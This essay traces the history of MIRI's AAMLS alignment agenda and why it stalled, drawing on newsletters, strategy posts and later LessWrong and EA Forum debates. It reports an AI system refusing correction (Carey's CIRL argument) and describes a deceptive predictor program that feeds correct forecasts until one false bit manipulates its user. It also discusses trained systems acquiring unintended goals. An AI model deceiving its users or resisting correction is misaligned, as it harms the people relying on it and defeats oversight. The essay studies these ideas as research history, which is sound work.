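Taylor admitted that she had mostly done other things, although she was officially the lead on AAMLS. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction. In November and December she tried to work out why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. From January she studied a problem called benign induction, and from February to April she thought about strategy and about how groups come to know things. She believed these were mostly better uses of her time, but regretted that they had made the official story "somewhat misleading".

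That story had mattered to MIRI's supporters and to Open Philanthropy, which had counted the new agenda in MIRI's favor. According to Taylor's dates, the agenda's leader had mostly moved to other work within about two months of the paper's release.

It is hard to say whether MIRI found the problems too hard or barely tried them. Taylor suggested that she kept finding other work more appealing perhaps because the AAMLS problems were so hard. That is plausible, but the agenda received a much shorter trial than the topics she compared it with. Logical uncertainty had been on MIRI's list since 2014 and produced its best result in 2016. If MIRI had judged it after a few months of half-hearted work, it might have looked intractable too.

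Early in 2017, Taylor worked on benign induction, the problem of how to stop a predictor like Solomonoff's from following a program that contains a reasoner with its own goals. This problem is closely related to the worry about neural networks. MIRI reported in April that she was working on it with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, a new colleague.

Suppose the predictor has received a million bits of data from a camera, and two programs have predicted every bit correctly. One describes the camera and the scene in front of it. The other simulates a world whose inhabitants work out that somebody is using their output as a forecast. They send correct bits until a false one will lead the user to do something they want. Since both programs fit the data so far, their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the second program is 10 bits shorter, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, and the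 predictor will follow its forecast even when the false bit comes. The second program might be shorter because simple laws can produce a complicated world, whereas a direct description of one camera has to include all its details.

Taylor had already argued that trained networks pose the same danger. So when she left the AAMLS problems for this one, she was still studying what goes on inside a learning system, but in an idealized form where she could hope to prove something.

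### Departures and new hires

On 25 July, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat". MIRI attributed the change to four full-time researchers joining and LaVictoire and Taylor leaving. Taylor was still on the team in the April strategy post, so she must have left between then and late July. The announcement doesn't list Critch, the third member of the original group, among the departures.

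The new researchers mostly strengthened the older program. In March, MIRI introduced Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google (MIRI, 2017). Eisenstat had worked there on automating the construction of deep learning models, but at MIRI he chose to study the foundations of reasoning and agency. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had helped with the logical induction paper, joined in June to work on similar questions, according to MIRI's staff page. The fourth, Abram Demski, was interested in gaps in formal theories. Eisenstat knew deep learning well, so a lack of relevant knowledge at MIRI can't fully explain why nobody took over Taylor's program.

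The departures explain why MIRI didn't revive the agenda better than they explain why it stalled. In March, while Taylor was still at MIRI, Soares had predicted limited progress on both relevant topics. Taylor had been working on other things since the previous autumn, and she gave her reasons for dropping the problems before MIRI announced that she was leaving.

MIRI was not short of money either. The same newsletter reported a gift of $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the largest MIRI had received. Contributions for the year totaled about $5.8 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 figure.

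### The official account

In its review of 2017, published in November 2018, MIRI wrote that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS because it had found the work "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas thus far" (MIRI, 2018). It still considered the problems highly important, returned to them regularly, and had held a workshop on them during 2017.

The explanation agrees with Taylor's, but MIRI wrote it more than a year after the event, in a single sentence and probably with her statement in mind, so it is not independent confirmation. Taylor's account is better evidence because it is earlier and includes facts that embarrassed her and MIRI. The review doesn't mention that the agenda's leader had spent most of her time on other things.

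According to the review, MIRI had planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017 and ended up slightly below that range. The largest difference from the plan arose because the AAMLS researchers had moved on to other projects, "on good terms". In April, then, MIRI still expected to pay them for the rest of the year, so it had probably not yet decided to close the program and let them go, although it might have expected them to work on something else.

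By the time of the review, MIRI had also rearranged its topics, so the rows for error tolerance and value specification were gone. A new category called robust delegation, about handing a task to another agent that one can trust, scored 4 for 2017 against a prediction of 1. MIRI had told donors in December 2017 that this category contained most of the AAMLS agenda. But the scores listed for earlier years are those of Vingean reflection, and the main result was on the old question of how an agent can trust its successors. (The review also changes some of the predictions for 2016. The 4 for that year now follows a prediction of 3, where the strategy post had given 1.)

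MIRI had stopped treating AAMLS as a program with its own staff, but some of the work in the new category continued to address its problems. In "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", Carey argued that a system that is unsure of its goal and learns about it from people may refuse correction if its assumptions about human values are badly wrong. Taylor and colleagues had made the same objection in a short passage on shutdown in their 2016 paper.

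### The new research directions

MIRI's new private research might also have drawn people away from AAMLS. In December 2017, MIRI told donors that it was acting on a 2015 idea to pursue several research programs at once when it could afford a larger team. It planned to try out more of its ideas in working software and wanted engineers, preferably with machine learning experience. It had already hired two, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, and hoped to add about ten research staff over two years, most of them engineers. It warned that most experiments fail and that donors shouldn't expect quick results.

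MIRI's shift toward private research might explain why more senior people didn't step in after work on AAMLS slowed in the autumn of 2016, but it can't explain the slowdown itself, because MIRI dated the shift to early 2017. Soares and Yudkowsky had planned to spend part of their time on AAMLS, and in April 2017 Soares handed over some of his management duties to do more research. MIRI didn't say which researchers worked on the private projects.

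Taylor had found that theory alone didn't solve the AAMLS problems, and MIRI was now hiring engineers who could run experiments. This suggests that it may have learned from the agenda's failure, but nobody outside MIRI could tell whether its private work continued the agenda with different methods or was unrelated to it.

The best-supported explanation for the end of AAMLS is that its problems were difficult for a small group that preferred proofs. This difficulty was already visible in the scores for 2016, and Taylor described it in detail. Her move to other work made the effort smaller than MIRI had announced, and the people most likely to resume it then left.

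### Whether opacity was a reason

Taylor didn't say that MIRI set the agenda aside because neural networks were too opaque. Neither did MIRI in its strategy post, its announcement of the departures or its review of 2017. The deliberate-bet defense would be much stronger if that had been the reason.

The opacity of neural networks partly explains why informed oversight was hard, since a supervisor who could see a system's reasons would have an easier job, but Taylor didn't single this problem out. Her three examples of philosophically hard problems were benign induction, logical uncertainty in reasoners with limited computing power, and goals about the outside world. All three arise even without neural networks, in the clean mathematical theories that MIRI had studied for years. The third arises there because a computer running Solomonoff's method can't identify which parts of its own hypotheses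 represent diamonds.

Opacity also doesn't explain the timing of the decision, because MIRI knew about it before 2017. Yudkowsky had written about it in 2008 and again, with Taylor and others, in the AAMLS paper. If MIRI had considered opacity a sufficient reason to avoid neural networks, it would have had that reason before it assigned half its researchers to the agenda.

In its December appeal, MIRI expressed a general preference for understandable designs and said that aligning most kinds of AGI after building them would probably require delays of several years. This is a reason to want an alternative to opaque systems, but MIRI tied it to its research as a whole and didn't use it to explain why it had given up on AAMLS.

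Taylor's plans and advice are also evidence that opacity was not the reason. She intended to keep thinking about how people could use machine learning systems safely, and she still recommended the AAMLS paper to newcomers. She advised people with a machine learning background to start with the problems in all the main agendas, including AAMLS, and then form their own view of how to solve alignment as a whole.

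## How MIRI and its critics have described the choice since 2018

MIRI said little at first about the private research it began in 2017. In November 2018, Soares described it to supporters in an update on the institute's new research directions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that set the digit reader's weights. Soares wanted new foundations designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align.

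Gradient descent works for many different tasks because the builders only need to know how to score the result. Soares hoped for a method that would apply as widely but leave people with a system they understood, even if it was slower or less convenient. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without returning to old-style symbolic AI, and to run experiments on some alignment problems. It would keep most of the results private by default.

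This comes closer to the defense that MIRI made a deliberate bet than anything MIRI published from 2013 to 2017. In autumn 2016, Soares told donors he hoped for techniques that were easier to understand than existing machine learning, but he didn't announce that MIRI was looking for a replacement for the method that trains neural networks. In 2018 he also conceded that many ways of attempting this were doomed, though he thought MIRI's had a chance, which somewhat supports the claim about the odds. But MIRI presented this research as new, so it can't explain why MIRI had chosen decision theory and logical uncertainty by 2014.

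In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the directions it had started in 2017, and said its research leaders were turning much of their attention to finding more promising ones. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022 after MIRI had scaled back. Because the work was private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the idea behind it had been hopeless or only harder than MIRI expected.

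### The mixture that Soares expected

Also in 2018, Bensinger responded on LessWrong to a claim that agent foundations research would mainly help with the hard problems of alignment if people planned to "eschew large-scale ML altogether". He didn't think this described MIRI's view. As he understood it, Soares thought that an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, would most likely combine ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks with things that "don't look like contemporary ML". Bensinger acknowledged that Christiano might still call this giving up on large-scale machine learning.

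In such a mixture, trained networks might recognize objects and speech while a different kind of component did the planning. Yudkowsky had accepted something similar in 2013, when Amodei asked him about a learned vision system. Bensinger was reporting a colleague's opinion and describing 2018, but his comment still makes it hard to argue that MIRI hoped for an AGI without any neural networks.

Bensinger thought the more important disagreement was about how hard it would be to solve the central problems with the machine learning of 2018. To explain MIRI's side, he quoted Yudkowsky's interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. Yudkowsky compared gradient descent to natural selection, which in effect trained human ancestors to spread as many copies of their genes as possible. Natural selection produced a general intelligence, but instead of that goal, people have hundreds of smaller ones, such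 as sweet food or their neighbors' respect, that used to help their genes spread. Yudkowsky expected much the same from any method like those in use. Researchers who trained a large network very hard to do X might get an intelligence that did X in training but had no explicit goal of doing X.

He thought nearly all of the difficulty was in getting a sufficiently advanced AI to do any particular thing. If people could get one to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe, he thought they would have done at least 90 percent of the work.

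Christiano gave three reasons to doubt the comparison:

- Evolution made no attempt to prevent this failure. People training an AI to care about X could include situations in which X and other likely goals call for different actions, and could use simple techniques to look for signs of what the AI was thinking.
- The people in charge needn't be far less intelligent than the system they are training, because a system nearly as capable could help them supervise it.
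- The task is easier than breeding a species to care about one precise thing. It is more like breeding animals to be docile, and he thought people might already be able to breed docile superhumans by fairly basic methods.

Bensinger agreed that the first point weakened the analogy. He added that everyone working on safety at MIRI and OpenAI believed that some kind of engineering would produce a safe and useful AGI, though they disagreed about what kind and how much.

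Yudkowsky's argument is more about training than opacity. If researchers could read a network's goals, they would notice that training had produced the wrong ones but would still need a way to produce the right ones. Taylor had described the same danger in early 2017. So by 2018 MIRI's staff had at least two objections to building AGI by gradient descent, and the deliberate-bet defense includes only one of them.

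### Two bets that MIRI lost

Cannell, who had argued with Soares in 2015 about whether the first AGI would resemble a brain, wrote on LessWrong in 2021 that MIRI had "bet heavily" against deep learning and lost just as heavily. Bensinger replied that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways".

Bensinger's first point was that before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be a big deal. Yudkowsky had expected approaches that were neither symbolic nor connectionist to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Bensinger's second point was that MIRI thought the deep learning of the day couldn't be aligned, so it had tried to come up with approaches that could be. He said MIRI had thought this "probably wouldn't succeed" but was worth trying.

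The remark about Go is about a forecast that AlphaGo's trained networks showed to be wrong, although some people count the program's search through moves as a symbolic method. The attempt to find more alignable approaches was a decision, which can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. For example, someone who pays a dollar for a one-in-ten chance of winning a hundred dollars has made a good bet, even though they will probably lose.

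This also makes the second statement hard to test. Suppose one person says a project had a 10 percent chance of success, another says 50 percent, and the project fails. Failure was 90 percent likely if the first person is right and 50 percent likely if the second is, so it favors the first by only 1.8 to 1. The failure reported in 2020 is therefore weak evidence that MIRI had expected to fail. An estimate written down in advance would be better evidence, but the 2014 agenda contains none.

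The two statements are separate, but a mistaken forecast could affect the decision. Suppose a clearer approach would take twenty years to develop, had a 20 percent chance of working, and would help only if nobody built an opaque AGI first. A researcher who thought there was an 80 percent chance of having twenty years would put the overall chance of success at 16 percent. If the real chance of having twenty years was 20 percent, the overall chance was 4 percent. Underestimating neural networks would then have made the project look four times as promising as it was. So a critic can accept that MIRI chose its approach deliberately and still think a bad forecast led it to overrate that approach's chance of success.

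Bensinger didn't say when MIRI made its bet, and he didn't apply his description to the whole decade. It fits the research Soares had announced in 2018 very well, and that research had failed only recently. It fits the 2014 agenda less well, because Soares and Fallenstein never mentioned neural networks in it, and in 2015 Soares told donors that the work would be useful whatever the architecture.

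Bensinger added that the most relevant bet MIRI could have lost was a different one, that deep learning would be too opaque to align. He didn't think MIRI had lost that bet, since MIRI was as pessimistic as ever. He asked Cannell how people could achieve a very good outcome if the first AGI came from the machine learning methods of 2021.

Cannell partly agreed that nobody could align such systems with high certainty. He thought people should aim first for an AGI at least slightly better aligned than a human, and that this deserved an emergency project even if the risk of doom was only 1 percent. He argued that an AGI's important properties would depend much more on its training data and environment than on its architecture, so people could limit its power by limiting what it learned about. In his view, an agent trained only on Atari games would be no threat, but one trained on the internet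 might be. He proposed that researchers then identify the human brain circuits that produce empathy and altruism, build something similar, and improve it in simulated worlds. He admitted that this testing might require a system that would already be dangerous if someone stole it.

Bensinger answered that Cannell was combining two problems. The first was to have an AGI carry out a single limited task that would stop anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. He thought people might have only months or a few years to solve it. The second was to use AGI to bring about a wonderful future, which people could take their time over once they were safe. He thought copying human altruism belonged to the second problem.

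He also wrote that, given enough time, computer scientists could achieve basically any practical goal, "including robustly aligning deep nets". On this view, opacity makes alignment slow rather than impossible, and there may not be enough time to do it. This is close to MIRI's warning to donors in December 2017 about delays of several years, and it explains why he imagined using the years before AGI to steer the field toward approaches that were easier to align.

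Bensinger agreed with Cannell that an AGI merely as well aligned as a person would remove nearly all the danger, but he expected either a catastrophe or a rescue long before anyone could build one. Another reader was more hopeful and thought researchers might understand the circuits behind empathy in years rather than decades. Cannell guessed that Bensinger disagreed with him either because he thought copying human altruism was much harder than building AGI with deep learning, or because he expected another kind of AGI to come first. Bensinger said that sounded right, but didn't say which reason was his.

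### The question of when Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2023, someone asked on LessWrong when, how and why Yudkowsky had changed his view of neural networks. The poster compared his 2008 blog post mocking their marketing with his TED talk from 2023. In the talk, he described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that people adjust until the systems inexplicably work. He guessed that something smarter than humanity was "zero to two" breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

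One reader wondered whether the 2008 passage criticized only the advertising. The longest answer, very probably by the essayist Gwern Branwen, was that Yudkowsky had never thought neural networks couldn't work. According to this answer, his main objection was that they were black boxes, which would be "insanely difficult" to make safe enough to trust with great power, compared with systems people designed to be mathematically tractable. The writer thought this was still true, and quoted Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies how networks work internally, as saying that people do not know what networks do.

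In Branwen's account, Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, and almost everyone else made the same mistake. In 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a great promoter of neural networks, could point to little more than a win in a contest on simple handwritten digits. Branwen allowed only one exception, Shane Legg, who later helped found DeepMind. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but he based this partly on discoveries in neuroscience that turned out to matter little.

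Branwen's answer is a good defense of Yudkowsky's intelligence but a weaker history of his reasons. Yudkowsky wrote only a few sentences about the opacity of neural networks in 2008, and calling opacity his main objection gives those sentences more weight than their place in his writing suggests. The answer also doesn't show that MIRI later chose its research because of opacity.

Another commenter disputed the claim that neural networks had been so unimpressive, citing work that Geoffrey Hinton presented in a 2007 lecture at Google. The commenter remembered it as the first real leap in the technology for decades. Hinton had trained a network to reproduce pictures of handwritten characters. Its layers shrank to a few dozen units and then widened again, so it had to find a compact way of describing each picture. It could learn this from large numbers of pictures without labels. A small second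 network then learned to read the characters from the compact descriptions.

As for the date, one reader guessed that AlphaGo had changed Yudkowsky's mind, having once heard from a MIRI employee that it surprised him. This is hearsay, but it fits MIRI's April 2017 strategy post, which cited AlphaGo in explaining the institute's new forecast. The post describes the staff as a whole, so it doesn't show what Yudkowsky himself thought.

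A LessWrong writer who had criticized Yudkowsky pointed out that he has since described his earlier skepticism as a wrong prediction. In reply, another reader asked which neural networks Yudkowsky was supposed to have said wouldn't work, since there had been several kinds and people now remember only the successful one. One commenter said that he and others whom deep learning had surprised had expected intelligence to need some kind of symbolic reasoning, and had therefore concentrated on explicit utility functions and formal decision theory. This is nearly the opposite of the deliberate-bet defense, because it attributes the choice of problems to a mistaken picture of intelligence. However, the commenter was speaking for a community of readers and gave no evidence about MIRI's decisions.

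### MIRI's history of itself in 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive the previous autumn, published a new strategy in January 2024 that included a short history of the earlier ones. By his account, MIRI turned to agent foundations research in 2013, while also trying to help the wider alignment field get started. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on new, more engineering-heavy research directions. It then spent several years considering what to do next.

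Bourgon therefore treated the agent foundations work and the later research as separate undertakings, which is another reason not to assume that MIRI already had its 2018 aims in 2014. He didn't mention neural networks or opacity as a reason for either, but we can infer little from that because he was explaining why MIRI was now prioritizing policy and public communication.

He explained that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It would continue some technical research, though with less hope than before. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought that people shouldn't attempt alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They preferred to wait for smarter humans, perhaps people whose minds had been copied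 into computers.

### A recollection from Facebook

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, other readers disputed Yarrow's recollection that Yudkowsky still favored symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016. One called it "made up" and quoted what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about the hopelessness of old-style symbolic AI. Yarrow insisted that Yudkowsky had said it in a Facebook group and had specifically denied that deep learning was the royal road to AGI. Another reader asked for the post and said that, if it existed, it would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

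Yarrow told this story several times on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity. The question on LessWrong in 2023 was very probably Yarrow's too, since it contains the same phrase about a royal road. The versions differ:

| Version | Date of the Facebook discussion | What Yarrow remembered |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2023 | Between 2014 and 2017 | Reading a discussion in which Yudkowsky doubted neural networks. His preference for symbolic AI was a less clear memory. |
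| Under the 2025 fundraiser | About 2015 or 2016 | Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI more likely to reach AGI. |
| A second EA Forum comment | In or around 2017 | Having an exchange with Yudkowsky, who said that symbolic AI would lead to AGI and deep learning wouldn't. |
| A third EA Forum comment | About 2015 to 2017 | Talking to Yudkowsky about it, which was partly why the memory was so vivid. |
| Corrections, January 2026 | About 2016 to 2018 | Exchanges with both Yudkowsky and Bensinger, with important details misremembered. |

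In Yarrow's 2023 version of the story, Yarrow had read a discussion and was unsure about the part on symbolic AI. In later versions, Yarrow had taken part in the discussion, and symbolic AI was the main point. Yarrow then found the old comments and, on 18 January 2026, added a correction to each of the EA Forum posts within half an hour. Without the corrections, the story would probably have become part of the case against MIRI.

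The corrections mean Yarrow's memory can't be used as evidence, but they don't show that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to succeed. Bensinger's 2021 concession is better support for the broader criticism, because he had no reason to invent it. His version also shows how the memory might have gone wrong. If Yudkowsky expected something that was neither symbolic nor connectionist, a listener who knew of only those two camps could easily have put him in the wrong one. Another reader in the dispute similarly noted that people use "good old-fashioned AI" for anything from logical deduction to everything except deep learning. He listed several methods in between, including probabilistic programming and programs that write other programs.

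Bensinger was also relying on memory. He was much better placed than Yarrow to know what MIRI had expected, but MIRI had already failed when he wrote that it had expected to probably fail.

### Whether a clearer kind of AI was possible

Around the start of 2026, a LessWrong commenter who had worked on and off in fields close to machine learning since the 1990s criticized MIRI on different grounds. Its papers from the 2010s reminded him of Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by writing down facts and logical rules. He thought MIRI and Cyc had both assumed that people could make the inner workings of intelligence mostly understandable.

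Someone replied that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc for years and wanted an approach based on probability, which might also be a mistake, but a different one. The critic accepted the correction but still had doubts, which he explained using a spam filter as an example. A simple probabilistic filter multiplies the odds of spam by a factor for each word, so anyone can see how each word affected the result. Suppose half of all messages are spam, the word "prize" appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of other mail, and "meeting" appears in 2 percent of spam and 20 percent of other mail. "Prize" multiplies the odds of spam by 20 and "meeting" divides them by 10. A message with both words has odds of 2 to 1, or about a 67 percent chance of being spam.

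The filter treats the words as unrelated, which is false but works well enough. Pictures are harder because one red pixel is almost no help in telling whether a robot is looking at an apple or a Coke can. The evidence lies in how thousands of pixels fit together. The critic said that any program that gets from the pixels to the answer includes at least one large table of numbers whose function nobody can interpret. If he is right, such programs are opaque because the world is complex, and choosing a different method won't help much.

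The critic objects to the alternative claim, and his objection would apply even if MIRI had made its bet for exactly the reasons Bensinger gave. The objection is stronger for seeing and hearing than for planning, and Yudkowsky had been willing to accept a learned component for recognizing objects. The critic also admitted that his impression of MIRI's papers came from reading abstracts, and that he would defer to people who had read them in detail.

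### What MIRI's staff said in 2025

Sabien, who had denied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was ever a crux, gave opacity less weight. He thought deep learning had made an already hard problem worse, because its systems are "grown rather than crafted". He compared Yudkowsky's guesses about architecture to guesses about the middle of a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. A spectator may guess every move wrong and still know that Stockfish will win.

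Critics in the thread answered that nobody can know how dangerous a machine will be without some assumptions about how it works. The chess comparison also fits awkwardly with Bensinger's account, since searching for more alignable approaches only makes sense if architecture matters a good deal to the outcome, and the comparison suggests that it hardly does. Sabien allowed that some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible, but he didn't say that MIRI had chosen its research in the hope of finding one.

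A prospective donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had been successes and which had been justifiable failures. An employee, probably Sabien again, said that in his own opinion the agent foundations work was a "slam dunk" at the time, because the team had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He was praising theory that helps people think about any kind of AI, and he didn't describe the work as an attempt to replace neural networks.

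He did use the word "bet" about another project, a research push by many people in 2020 and 2021 on a speculative idea he didn't identify. He thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" and that it had produced essentially nothing. He added that MIRI's staff seem fairly well calibrated when they estimate a project's chance of working out, but he gave no figures. His dates overlap only partly with the research that MIRI began in 2017 and reported as disappointing in December 2020, so he may have meant the last stage of that research or something that came after it.
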